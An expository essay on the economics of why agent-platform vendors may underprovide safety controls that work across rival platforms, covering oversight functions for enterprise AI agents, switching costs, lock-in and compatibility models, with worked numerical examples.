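# Why platform vendors underprovide safety controls that work across rival systems

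## Agent oversight across several vendors, and the economics needed to discuss it

An AI agent is a language model wrapped in software that runs it in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a database or a payment system, reads the result and plans again. Companies build and run agents on agent platforms, which are services sold by Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Salesforce, SAP and others. Most platforms come with a control plane, the software layer from which an organisation registers, monitors and restricts its agents, which is separate from the layer where the agents run. A company that runs agents on two or more platforms has a multi-vendor deployment. Such a company can use portable controls, which are safety controls that work on rival platforms and keep working if the company changes vendor. Both engineering and economics bear on whether vendors supply too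 few of these controls, and why they might.

### One complaint, three platforms

A customer of an imaginary bank writes that a shop charged her card twice for £240. The bank's customer-service agent, on platform A, reads the complaint and asks a finance agent on platform B for a refund. The finance agent approves it and sends a job to an agent on platform C, which runs code that posts £240 to her account. The posting succeeds but the confirmation never arrives, so after a minute the finance agent sends the job again, and the customer is refunded £480 in total.

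Each vendor's console shows the bank's staff a different piece of this.

| Console | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Platform A | The conversation, one refund request, one reply confirming it | Everything that happened after the request |
| Platform B | A request from another agent, an approval for £240, one call that timed out and one that succeeded | The customer's words, and whether the first call moved money |
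| Platform C | Two jobs from an authorised caller, both completed | Any sign that both jobs answer one complaint |

All three records are accurate, but none shows that one complaint led to two refunds. An employee would discover this only by comparing the logs and matching times and amounts. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposed contract for keeping control when a company changes agent providers, describes the same problem with a purchase order. The supplier may have received the order even though no reply came back, and an agent that takes over the work cannot reliably tell whether it did.

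A chain like this can also break a rule without any single step breaking one. Suppose the finance agent may read the fraud team's notes, and the service agent may write to customers. If the finance agent passes a note back along the chain and the service agent includes it in the chat, the bank has warned a suspect. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that standard access control will not reliably catch an agent that crosses an information barrier by combining two permitted steps.

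Shared protocols do not provide oversight across vendors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. Together they let the bank's three agents work with each other. But GlobalData analyst Dunlap observes in *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches* that although vendors have generally adopted or endorsed both protocols, the control planes above them remain proprietary.

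### How many organisations are in the bank's position

Most organisations that have seriously adopted agents probably use more than one agent platform. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) provides the most direct count, finding that 5% of organisations use a single platform, 44% use two or three, and 43% use four or more. It surveyed 445 IT and security professionals online in September and November 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that Zenity paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Zenity sells security for agents across many platforms, so it stands to benefit from a finding that companies use several.

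A survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat produced a similar result, though. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported that 85% of 107 enterprises use two or more orchestration tools (software that coordinates what agents do and when), with a median of three. That count includes developer kits and in-house tools, so some of the 85% may depend on only one outside vendor. Respondents to these surveys also select themselves, as Marshall (2026) acknowledges about a wave of 169 respondents in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Both the sample and the leading platform have changed from wave to wave, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

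The IBM Institute for Business Value's *Elusive threats, elastic defense* reports a larger figure, an average of 27 AI products from 10 vendors per organisation. It draws on a survey of 1,000 executives that IBM ran with the security company Palo Alto Networks. The figure covers AI products of every kind, so it doesn't show how many agent platforms organisations use.

Companies can end up with this arrangement without choosing it, because agents often come with software they bought for another purpose. Salesforce reports that organisations' existing agents are split almost evenly between prebuilt (36%), embedded in enterprise platforms (34%) and built in-house (30%).

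### The five functions of oversight

To keep its agents in hand the bank has to do five things, and each one requires something of the platform underneath.

Oversight starts with an inventory of every agent and its owner, tools and version, because nobody can restrict an agent they do not know about. The inventory stays correct only if the platform reports each agent's deployment and retirement as they happen. The consulting firm BCG describes this automatic registration as a core part of a company-wide control plane, and notes that each platform manages its own governance by default. Many companies lack a complete inventory. The Cloud Security Alliance found unknown agents in 82% of enterprises (*82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 2026). In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders for the vendor Cequence Security, 47% lacked a reliable inventory (Mascellino,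 *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 2026).

Identity means that each agent has its own credential, which other systems can recognise and the bank can revoke. The platform must accept identities that the bank issues centrally, and must pass along whom an agent is acting for. Companies are far from this. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 43% of surveyed companies use a shared or generic account for agents, 36% give an agent its own dedicated identity, and many do both. If the bank's finance agent shares an account with ten other programs, nobody can tell from platform C's log which of the eleven asked for the second refund.

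Telemetry is the logs, traces and measurements that a running system emits about what it does. The platform has to release these records in a form that other tools can read, and carry one reference number through the whole chain so that the bank can see when two refunds came from the same complaint. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines what investigators outside a company could learn about its agents, describes enterprise telemetry as detailed but vendor-specific or proprietary. The bank has better access than an outside investigator, but it still has to reconcile the formats. Just over 46% of the leaders in Mascellino's report could not easily produce a complete trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways of keeping track of agents.

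Policy enforcement applies a rule before an action takes effect. It needs a checkpoint that every relevant action must pass through and that can refuse an action. How well the checkpoint works depends on its mode and its coverage, both of which Majid found described in the documentation for Amazon's agent platform. The platform's gateway can either block a forbidden call or only record that it would have blocked it. The gateway's policies apply to tool calls made over MCP but not to some other kinds of MCP request.

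Stopping an agent is the hardest of the five. The platform must offer a command that suspends the agent, and the bank must also deal with work the agent has already handed on. Halting the service agent on platform A does not stop a job that platform C has begun. Halting the finance agent between its two calls would have prevented the second refund but left the first in doubt. Mascellino reports that 32.2% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Of Plumb's respondents, 21% said their only control on agents' spending was logs they could read afterwards.

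### Seeing an agent, and having authority over it

A dashboard that lists all three of the bank's agents lets staff see them, but staff have authority over the finance agent only if they can halt it from that dashboard or write a rule there that blocks its next payment. Sales material often blurs this distinction. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a review of governance products from 46 vendor families, warns buyers that a product can inventory AI across a whole company yet control only part of it. Inventory and telemetry let staff see what agents are doing, enforcement and stopping give staff authority over them, and identity supports both.

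Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* makes a good argument for placing authority outside the platform. It argues that oversight must sit outside the agent's own execution loop so that people can still intervene when the platform itself behaves unpredictably. It compares this to JPMorgan, where a risk function checks models independently of the teams that build them. Yet the control planes Forrester found were early and uneven, and most were embedded in a single vendor's ecosystem.

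An outside tool can only do what the platform lets it do. Outward reach is the ability of one vendor's control tool to act on agents that run on rivals' platforms. Outside access is the permission and interfaces a vendor gives other firms' tools to observe or stop agents on its own platform. If vendor A sells the bank a console that can halt the finance agent on B's platform, A has outward reach, but normally only because B grants outside access. A vendor might want outward reach but be reluctant to grant outside access, because reach makes its console the place from which the customer runs everything, while access gives that position to another firm. An independent supplier sells controls for many platforms but owns none, so it has no platform access to offer in a bargain.

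The bank can work around this by revoking the credential that platform C uses to post refunds. It owns the ledger, so it doesn't need any vendor's agreement. But this also blocks every legitimate refund, and the finance agent keeps running and resubmitting jobs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, would place the bank in the simplest of three tiers, "singular governance", where one organisation governs every agent and can act on the whole system by itself. The bank formally fits that description, but in practice its power over the finance agent extends about as far as platform B's commands and the bank's own access controls allow.

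### What it costs to leave

Suppose the bank grows tired of platform B and wants to move the finance agent to another vendor. The switching cost is whatever it must spend or lose in moving. Part of that is the agent itself, and part is the oversight built around it:

- Policies. The bank must rewrite its rules in the new platform's terms, and the terms may not match. Majid found one agent tool in which an approval covers a single call and another in which it can cover a category of commands for a whole session. A rule that a manager must approve large refunds would change its meaning between the two.
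- Agent identities. The new agent needs new credentials, and the ledger, the fraud database and the agents on platforms A and C all have to recognise them.
- Audit history. The old records stay in B's format and perhaps in B's storage. They include unfinished business, such as a refund whose outcome nobody has confirmed, and a replacement agent without that record might pay it again.
- Staff skills. The people who know B's console, its alerts and its quirks have to learn another.

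An article in VentureBeat lists similar items (permissions, credentials, audit logs, memory, monitoring) and concludes that once these live with one provider, changing provider is less like changing models and more like changing infrastructure. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports an October 2026 survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working application over the past year. Of those, 70% said the change took a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. The survey did not cover changing platforms, which would presumably take more work because more has to move.

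A customer is locked in when its switching cost lets the vendor charge more or deliver less than a new customer would accept. If leaving vendor B would cost the bank £2 million, B can overcharge it by nearly that much in total before the bank would save money by leaving. Portable controls would lower the switching cost because the bank could take its policies, identities and history with it.

A complement is a product that makes another product more valuable, as a monitoring tool does for an agent platform. The bank will trust the finance agent with more work if it can monitor the agent properly, and B earns more when the agent does more work, so B has a commercial reason to want good controls, whoever makes them. But B may also gain from foreclosure, which means denying or degrading the access that a rival needs in order to compete. B might refuse an independent supplier's tool altogether,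 or send it logs an hour late and withhold the stop command, so that the bank ends up buying B's own console. A refusal alone does not prove that motive, because B might also be concerned that an attacker could misuse an interface that lets outsiders halt the bank's agents.

### What counts as underprovided

Vendors underprovide a control when they supply less of it than its cost and its full benefit to customers and outsiders would justify. Suppose, for illustration, a stop command that works across platforms A, B and C would cost £6 million a year to build and maintain. The banks and other firms that use the platforms would avoid £5 million a year in losses. People with no contract with any platform, such as account holders and shops that receive mistaken payments, would avoid another £3 million. The total benefit of £8 million exceeds the cost, so the command is worth having, and vendors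 underprovide it if none of them supplies it. If the benefit were only £4 million, they would be right not to build it. Judging whether a missing feature is underprovided therefore requires some idea of what it would cost and whom it would help.

Vendors' lost profits should not count as a cost in this calculation. If the command let customers bargain harder and B lost £2 million a year in margin, the customers would keep that £2 million. The loss would give B a motive to hold back, but it would not reduce the command's overall value.

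There are three explanations for how vendors handle safety controls that work across rival platforms. The lock-in explanation is that vendors hold back portable controls because customers who can take their controls with them can leave more easily. The competition explanation is that customers who use several platforms will pay for controls that span them, so vendors and independent suppliers will fill any shortfall to win their business. The third explanation, outside harms and weak demand, is that the shortfall would persist even if no vendor wanted to lock customers in, because outsiders bear part of the damage that agents do and customers will not pay enough to prevent it.

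## The case that vendors hold back portable controls to protect lock-in

Economists worked out most of the lock-in argument in the 1980s, with products such as telephones and mainframe computers in mind. It covers how much a seller can charge a customer who would find it costly to leave, and which sellers want their products to work with their rivals'.

### How switching costs turn into profit

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey that became a handbook chapter in 2007, start with a simple case. Two identical vendors compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit in the first period to a price for the second. Suppose that serving a bank costs either vendor $1 million a year, and that switching vendors would cost the bank $500,000. In the second year, the bank's current vendor can charge just under $1.5 million, because switching to a rival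 that charged only its cost of $1 million would cost the bank $1.5 million in total. Both vendors expect this, so they compete for the bank in the first year until the price falls to $500,000. Over the two years, the bank pays $2 million, which equals the cost of serving it.

In this case lock-in costs the bank nothing overall, because the early discount cancels out the later overcharge. Any argument that lock-in does harm therefore has to rest on how real markets differ from this case.

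*The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) models two vendors whose products differ. Prices are lower in the first period than in the second, but they can be higher in both periods than they would be without switching costs. Buyers realise that a vendor with a large market share will charge more later, so an early discount attracts them less, and vendors have less reason to offer one.

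Real markets also keep gaining new customers. In *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs*, Farrell and Shapiro (1988) found that the firm with attached customers typically concentrates on serving them and leaves new buyers to its rival. Switching costs can therefore encourage entry, so a steady supply of new agent platform vendors does not show that customers of the old ones are free to leave.

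Most important for safety, a vendor can exploit a locked-in customer through low quality as well as high prices. Farrell and Klemperer add that fixing the price by contract does not easily solve this when quality is hard to specify. A bank can agree on a three-year subscription fee, but it would struggle to specify how complete the logs must be, or how fast a stop command must work, for agents that nobody has built yet.

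### Why the leader gains least from compatibility

Many products become more valuable as more people use them. An agent platform with many customers, for example, is likely to attract more ready-made connectors, more consultants and more staff who already know it. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) found that firms selling such products tend to oppose compatibility with rivals' products if they have large networks or strong reputations, even when compatibility would make society better off. Firms with small networks tend to favour it.

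In their model buyers first form expectations about how many people will join each network. Firms then decide how much to sell, and in equilibrium the expectations turn out to be right. A firm receives the price

p = A + v(y) − z

where A is the most that any buyer would pay for the product without a network (after subtracting production costs), v(y) is the extra value of a network with y users, and z is the number of units that all firms sell. If the products are incompatible, y counts only the firm's own customers. If they are compatible, y counts everyone's. In equilibrium each firm's sales equal its price, so its profit is its sales squared, and buyers' total surplus is z²/2.

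Suppose A is 10, a network of 12 users adds 14 to the product's value, and a network of 17 adds 15.5. If the products are incompatible and buyers expect everyone to choose the leader, the leader sells 12 units at a price of 12 and earns 144. The rival sells nothing, and buyers gain 72. If the products are compatible, each firm sells 8.5 units at a price of 8.5 and earns 72.25, and buyers gain 144.5. Compatibility raises the total benefit from 216 to 289, but the leader would refuse it even if it were free, because its profit falls by about half.

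The rival could offer to pay the leader to agree, but this would barely help because compatibility raises the two firms' joint profit only from 144 to 144.5. Together they would spend at most 0.5 on compatibility that is worth 73 to society. Katz and Shapiro prove more generally that any move to full compatibility that raises the industry's profits benefits society, but that firms may pass up beneficial moves because they cannot capture everything buyers gain.

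These results depend on some strong assumptions:

- Compatibility has a fixed cost and does not make each unit more expensive to produce. If it raised unit costs enough, firms could want too much compatibility.
- All buyers place the same value on the network.
- The market runs for one period, so nobody builds up a customer base and then exploits it.
- The clearest results concern complete compatibility across the industry. When only some firms join, the firms that do may gain partly at the expense of those left out.
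- Each buyer chooses at most one brand.

The last assumption fits agent platforms poorly, since most companies that have seriously adopted agents seem to use several platforms. A bank on platforms A, B and C has access to all three networks, so A's size does less to lock the bank in. Portable controls also make platforms only partly compatible. They let one set of rules cover agents on several platforms, but they don't make a connector written for A work on B. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of the leader's incentive than to its strength.

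Much also depends on who can make products compatible. Katz and Shapiro distinguish a standard, which every participating firm must agree to, from an adapter, which one firm can build alone. Honeywell built an adapter in the 1960s, a program that let its mainframes run software written for IBM's. An outside control tool resembles an adapter, but it needs access to the platform, so in practice the leader may be able to block it. Blocking it isn't always bad for society, because a small firm may build an adapter mainly to take customers from the leader, which benefits the firm without an equal benefit to anyone else.

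Ideally, a vendor would make it easy for customers to join and hard for them to leave. Farrell and Klemperer cite an account of Gillette and its competitors, which tried to make blades that fitted one another's razors while designing razors that took only their own blades. The equivalent for an agent platform is a console that can reach rivals' agents, combined with tight limits on outside access to the platform's own agents.

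Vendors can sometimes profit more from compatibility than from lock-in. Suppose vendor A can produce a platform for 4 and controls for 10, while vendor B's costs are the reverse. If customers must buy both from one vendor, each vendor's total cost is 14, and competition drives the price down to 14. If customers can mix, A can charge just under 10 for its platform and B just under 10 for its controls, so the customer pays about 20 and both vendors profit. In models of this kind, which Farrell and Klemperer review, firms with different strengths may want more compatibility than their customers do. The result can reverse when more than two firms make each part. Still, a leader with a strong platform and weak controls might welcome other firms' tools.

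### A leader's sums

Suppose a market leader has 1,000 customers, and leaving would cost each of them $500,000, including $150,000 to rebuild controls, from policies to staff skills. The leader could offer a portable control that removes this $150,000. It would cost $40,000 per customer to supply, be worth $100,000 to the customer in fewer mistakes and easier audits, and spare outsiders $80,000 of harm. Suppose also that the leader can currently turn every dollar of switching cost into a dollar of extra margin, and that it would charge the full $100,000 for the control.

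| Party | Change per customer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | −$90,000 | Receives $100,000, spends $40,000 and loses $150,000 in margin |
| Customer | +$150,000 | Pays what the control is worth, and escapes $150,000 of overcharging |
| Outsiders | +$80,000 | Suffer less harm |
| Everyone together | +$140,000 | The $150,000 moves from leader to customer and cancels out |

Across all its customers the leader would lose $90 million by supplying something worth $140 million to everyone together.

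The general condition is simple. Let b be the control's value to the customer, c its cost, e the harm it spares outsiders, k the switching cost it removes, and r the share of k that the leader would otherwise collect as margin. The leader can charge at most b, so it supplies the control only if

b − c ≥ r × k

Society gains from the control whenever b + e − c is above zero. The leader underprovides it when this is true but the leader's own condition fails. In the example, b − c is $60,000 and k is $150,000, so the leader refuses to provide the control if it can collect more than 40% of k. If it can collect all of k, it refuses whenever rebuilding controls costs more than $60,000, which is 12% of the total switching cost.

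The most serious omission from these sums is that customers might pay for the freedom to leave. The $100,000 covers only the benefits of better control. A customer that expected $150,000 of overcharging would pay up to $250,000 for a control that prevented it. At that price, the leader would make $60,000 and have no reason to refuse. So the lock-in explanation holds only if something prevents this deal. Customers might refuse because they would be paying now to avoid overcharging that might never happen, and they couldn't be sure the control would work on a rival's platform until they tried to leave. The leader might also take the money and raise some other fee.

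These calculations also cover only existing customers. In the simple model at the start of this section, a vendor returns its future lock-in profits to new customers as an early discount. If it gives up $150,000 of lock-in profit on a new customer, it can cut the discount by the same amount, so selling that customer the portable control leaves it up to $60,000 better off. A leader that must offer everyone the same product would therefore need at least 1,500 new customers to make up for its losses on the 1,000 it already has. It could find that many in a fast-growing market but might never do so in a mature one.

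The calculation also omits the work customers save when they switch vendors. If one in ten customers switched, portable controls would save another $15,000 per customer on average, raising society's gain to $155,000. The calculation does not cover challengers, which have few locked-in customers to protect.

### How much of the switching cost comes from controls

The 12% threshold is low, but it is hard to tell whether controls exceed it. VentureBeat lists controls among the things that tie a company to a provider, but doesn't estimate their share of the switching cost. Marshall's survey covered changes of model rather than of platform. Neither source gives a cost for moving policies or audit records, so the $150,000 figure is an assumption.

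Economists have estimated switching costs in other markets, usually by inferring them from what people bought. Farrell and Klemperer report an estimate for Norwegian bank borrowers of about 4% of the loan's value. They also describe Greenstein's research on US federal agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. The agencies were likely to buy again from their existing vendor, even after Greenstein accounted for other reasons why that vendor might have suited them. But researchers cannot tell from purchase records whether a customer stayed because of its controls, its data or its staff's habits. To distinguish these reasons, they would need the project accounts of companies that had switched vendors, with the hours spent on policies, credentials and records listed separately.

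AI may be making it easier to switch platforms. Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, accept that market leaders have little incentive to allow data exchange that would weaken lock-in, but argue that AI agents make such exchange much cheaper and that platforms can't effectively prevent it. Agents can translate between data formats and write the connecting code. Where a service offers no suitable interface, they can operate its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test of how well agents complete tasks on websites, the best success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%.

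This is a strong objection to treating k as fixed. If an agent can rewrite a bank's policies for a new platform in an afternoon, the policies no longer tie the bank to the old one. Translation is less helpful when two platforms have no equivalent rule, as Majid found with the scope of approvals. Marro and Torr themselves warn that agents can invent mappings between fields or leave out important ones, corrupting data without anyone noticing. A bank might tolerate that in a marketing database but not in the rules that govern refunds, so it would have to check the translated rules, which may cost more than translating them. Marro and Torr also warn that lock-in may move to whichever company supplies the translating agents.

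Audit records may become harder to leave behind when a customer switches platforms. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that when agents develop software, they learn and improve from logs and traces that once served only to diagnose faults, and they read policies directly as instructions. The argument concerns software engineering, but it would apply to the bank's finance agent if the bank used past refunds to improve it. If the bank then switched platforms without those records, it would lose some of the agent's competence as well as the audit trail.

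Controls could become a smaller or larger part of what makes it hard to leave a vendor. Policies seem likely to become easier to move. Moving identities probably depends more on the owners of other systems, who must each agree to recognise the new credentials even if translation improves.

### Whether switching costs raise prices at all

Economists also disagree about whether switching costs make markets less competitive. In *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs*, Beggs and Klemperer (1992) modeled two firms in a market that continues indefinitely, with new customers arriving and some old ones leaving in every period. They found that switching costs raised prices and profits, and that this result did not depend much on their assumptions.

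In *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (working paper 2006, journal version 2009), Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi dispute this. They point out that Beggs and Klemperer assumed customers never switch once they have bought. When Dubé and colleagues allowed some switching between products that differ, average prices first fell and then rose as switching costs increased. In one example, the customer stayed with the same firm 77% of the time, and the average price was still lower than with no switching costs.

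Switching costs give a firm a reason to raise prices for the customers it already has, and a reason to cut prices to win customers who will be worth more later. When switching costs are moderate, the second reason can outweigh the first. Dubé and colleagues confirmed this by simulating firms that ignored the future and so had no reason to invest in winning customers. In those simulations, prices always rose with switching costs. Prices also rose when the products were identical.

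Dubé and colleagues used household purchase records for refrigerated orange juice and margarine to see which case was realistic. They estimated switching costs of 15% to 60% of the purchase price, and found that costs of this size led to lower prices in their model. The result held even when they made the switching costs several times larger.

This weakens any claim that lock-in always makes customers pay more, but it does less to weaken the explanation of why a leader would withhold controls. A supermarket charges everyone the same price for orange juice, whereas software vendors often negotiate with each business customer. Farrell and Klemperer note that the pattern of early bargains and later overcharging is clearest when sellers can charge new and existing customers different prices. Dubé and colleagues also explored these forces in a simple model with two equally matched firms. In their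 main example, the firm with the loyal customer raised its price as switching costs grew, but the average price fell because its rival cut its own. In other cases, at low switching costs, both firms' prices fell.

Telephone numbers provide closer evidence because a portable number, like a portable control, removes one obstacle to switching but not the others. Farrell and Klemperer report Viard's finding that the largest carrier cut its prices substantially when American businesses became able to keep their toll-free numbers after changing carriers. They also report that the American wireless industry strongly resisted number portability. Both facts fit the lock-in explanation well. But a telephone number is a single item with the same meaning on every network, so it is much easier to move than a set of policies, and portable controls may reduce lock-in by less.

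### What this view predicts

If lock-in explains the shortfall, vendors with many customers should restrict outside access more than smaller vendors with similar technology. Security concerns alone would not produce that pattern, because an interface that lets outsiders stop agents is dangerous on a small platform too. Market leaders should also extend their own controls to rival systems faster than they let outsiders control agents on their platforms, as the razor makers did with their blades.

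If platform leaders are protecting lock-in, we would expect them to offer only limited portability. They could let another firm's tool list their platform's agents with little risk of losing customers, since a customer that left would still have to rebuild its policies and identities. For the same reason, they would offer basic log exports fairly readily. They would be most reluctant to let customers take away policies in a form that works elsewhere, or audit histories complete enough for a replacement agent to use. They would also resist letting an outside console stop agents, because that would make the underlying platform easier to replace.

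If vendors are protecting lock-in, portability should also come late. Delay preserves a market leader's margin on existing customers, so the leader should wait until lost sales or a regulator makes waiting more expensive than changing. A vendor that is still winning most of its customers, however, has more to gain from being easy to leave, so it might open its platform while the market grows and restrict it once growth slows. That reversal would be stronger evidence for the lock-in explanation than restrictions present from the start. The explanation would be hard to sustain if a leader with a large, settled customer base let outside tools stop its agents and let customers take their policies and full histories elsewhere, without pressure from a regulator or the threat of losing business.

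## The case that competition leads vendors to supply them

The threat of losing business may be enough to make vendors supply portable controls, even without regulatory pressure. Proponents of this view argue that good outside tools make a platform worth more, that a small vendor has more customers to win than to lose, and that every vendor wants to own the console that a company uses to govern all its agents.

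### Why a platform owner might welcome outside tools

Even a monopolist wants good complements for its platform, because they let it charge more for the platform. Farrell and Weiser (2003) call this idea "internalizing complementary efficiencies", or ICE, in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*.

They illustrate it with a company that has a monopoly on a games console. If independent studios compete to write the games, the games are worth $100 to each person who buys a console. If the company takes over the games, they are worth only $70, so buyers will pay $30 less for the console. A company that made $20 per buyer from its games would be $10 worse off. If it could make $40, it would take over, but in this simple case the takeover would then increase the total value.

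The same reasoning applies to vendor B, which earns more when the bank can monitor the finance agent well. B gains nothing by forcing a worse console on the bank, because any money it made that way could have been charged for the platform instead. B also has rivals, so if the bank can't use its preferred tool on B's platform, it can put its next agent on another one. *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that platforms may use their degree of openness to set themselves apart from competitors.

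ICE is consistent with a closed platform sometimes being better than an open one. If buyers can't judge the quality of add-ons, poor suppliers can damage the market, and the platform's owner benefits everyone by keeping them out. Security tools may be hard to judge in this way, since a bank may not discover that a stop command is unreliable until it needs to use it. A vendor that admits only tools it has certified could be protecting its customers.

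### Eight exceptions

Farrell and Weiser describe eight situations in which a monopolist might close its platform even though openness would create more value. Most have a plausible equivalent among agent platforms.

| Exception | Why the owner closes the platform | Possible equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated prices ("Baxter's Law") | It can't raise the platform's price, so it takes its profit from add-ons | Probably none, since vendors set their own prices |
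| Price discrimination | Controlling add-ons lets it charge more to customers who will pay more | A vendor charges banks heavily for audit features and blocks cheaper substitutes |
| Potential competition | An add-on may become a rival or help one to enter | A cross-platform console makes the platforms under it easier to replace |
| Bargaining problems | The two sides can't agree, or inventors expect harsh terms and don't invent | A supplier avoids building for a platform whose owner could later raise the access fee |
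| Incompetent incumbents | Managers misjudge the firm's interests | The team selling the vendor's own console resists helping competitors |
| Option value | It fears that it could never close the platform again | A vendor withholds a stop command that it might be unable to withdraw later |
| Regulatory strategy | Opening one interface may lead regulators to demand others | A vendor restricts logs to avoid having to open its stop command |
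| Incomplete complementarity | People who don't use the platform also buy the add-on | A console earns money from agents on other platforms |

The exception for potential competition fits control planes especially well. In the 1990s, Netscape's web browser made computers running Microsoft's Windows more useful. But developers could write programs for the browser instead of for Windows, which might eventually have made it easier for other operating systems to compete. A US court found that Microsoft saw this as a serious threat and campaigned to undermine the browser. Similarly, a console that holds the bank's policies and identities for platforms A, B and C makes B's platform more valuable now but also easier to replace later.

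Incomplete complementarity, where some customers buy the add-on without the platform, also matters. Farrell and Weiser imagine a hotel at a beach resort that takes over the local restaurant trade. Overnight guests will pay less for rooms if meals are expensive, but day-trippers don't rent rooms, so the hotel keeps what it overcharges them. Similarly, some demand for a cross-platform console always comes from outside the vendor's own platform, because the console covers agents that run elsewhere. If most buyers need a console that covers the leader's platform, the leader can damage a competing console's business on every platform by refusing it access to that one.

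The option-value exception can keep a platform closed even when its owner suspects that openness would pay. Suppose the owner can make $10 per customer by keeping add-ons to itself. Opening the platform would add either $6 or $12 to what customers will pay, with equal probability. If the owner can close the platform again when the gain is only $6, it can expect $11, so it opens. If it can never close the platform again, it can expect only $9, so it stays closed. A vendor might reason this way about offering a stop command that it could not withdraw once banks had built their emergency procedures around it.

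Farrell and Weiser found no comparable reasons for a monopolist to open its platform too much, so its mistakes should mostly be in closing it too much. They leave open whether ICE or its exceptions are more common. ICE is a good reason to expect agent-platform vendors to allow outside tools that improve their own platforms. It is a weaker reason to expect them to allow portable controls, because the exceptions for potential competition and incomplete complementarity apply most strongly to products that work across platforms.

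### A challenger's sums

The market leader in the earlier example would lose $90,000 on each of its 1,000 customers by supplying a portable control. A challenger with 100 customers and the same costs would lose $90,000 on each, or $9 million in total. But the control would also make it easier for the leader's customers to leave. If 5% of them moved to the challenger, and each brought in $300,000 of profit, the challenger would gain $15 million and be $6 million better off overall. It would break even if 3% moved.

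A larger vendor would need to win a larger share of the leader's customers to break even. A vendor with 500 customers would need to win 15% of them. The leader could never break even by pursuing the challenger's customers, because it would lose $90 million and gain at most $30 million.

A firm may therefore favor compatibility as a challenger but resist it once it leads the market. Farrell and Klemperer cite an account in which the maker of the word processor WordPerfect sought compatibility with WordStar when WordStar dominated the market, but later resisted compatibility with WordPerfect's challengers.

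The 5% figure depends on how the leader responds. The portable control cuts each customer's switching cost by $150,000, so the leader could keep most of its customers by charging each of them $150,000 less. The largest American carrier did roughly this when toll-free numbers became portable. Customers would gain from the lower prices, but the challenger would win only those who preferred its platform so strongly that the leader could not profitably match its offer.

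The challenger also needs outside access to the leader's platform. Its tool must read a customer's policies and records there to transfer them, and must be able to monitor and stop the customer's agents there until the move is complete. If the leader refuses access, the challenger doesn't gain the $15 million. If the challenger has to commit before it knows whether it will get access, and would lose the $9 million either way, it should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of access is at least 60%. After a refusal, it would probably lose less than $9 million, because a control that doesn't work on the leader's platform does little to help the challenger's customers move there.

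Smaller firms that a leader shuts out can also make their products work with one another's and compete as a group. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, has formed an 11-member alliance for governing AI across vendors, according to Frontier's *ServiceNow’s Control Tower Alliance Turns AI Governance Into a Cross-Vendor Control-Plane Decision* (2026). Its members include OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, so the alliance is not limited to small challengers.

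### The prize for governing everyone's agents

A leading vendor may want its controls to work on small rivals' platforms even if it has no interest in those rivals' customers. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, of which 200 run on vendor A's platform, and A charges $100 a year to govern each one. A would earn $20,000 a year from a console that covers only its platform and $100,000 from one that covers every agent. The wider console also shows A what the company runs on rival platforms. Because employees register each new agent in it, A has a regular opportunity to suggest its own platform.

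Vendors have begun to compete for this role. In 2025, Microsoft introduced Agent 365 as "the control plane for AI agents", including agents built on other companies' platforms. Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in it since its launch in May. In *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, Hinchcliffe (2026) interprets AWS's latest announcements as a bid to govern agents' work as well as supply the computing power. The research firm Gartner now ranks agent management platforms as a separate market. Quickenden (2026), in *Microsoft “leads” Gartner “AI Agent Management Platform” Magic Quadrant*, reports that Gartner defines them as software that manages agents regardless of where they run.

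However, a vendor can reach into a rival's platform only if the rival grants it access. Suppose reaching into the other's platform is worth $5 million to each of two similar vendors, and letting the other in costs each of them $3 million. If they exchange access, each gains $2 million. But each would gain more by getting access without granting it, so neither will open up except as part of a deal.

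A market leader might lose $8 million by letting a rival in. Exchanging access would then leave the leader $3 million worse off, and the rival would gain only $2 million, too little to compensate the leader. Independent suppliers have no access to offer in return, so they must pay for it or rely on customers to demand it. Large customers may have the power to do so, especially if they already run agents on several platforms and can easily put their next agent on a different one.

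### Getting in without permission

A leader's refusal matters less if AI agents can get around it. Marro and Torr argue that agents can operate websites as people do. If so, they can also operate a vendor's console. The bank could give an AI agent an employee's login to platform B's console and have it list the finance agent's recent actions, download the logs and press the pause button. The bank would then have a crude portable control that B never agreed to provide.

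But it could not enforce policy in advance, because an agent that operates a console can't create a checkpoint that B doesn't offer. The connection would also be fragile. Marro and Torr warn that a small change to a web page can break an agent's workflow in ways that are hard to see, so the bank might not notice until it urgently needed to stop something.

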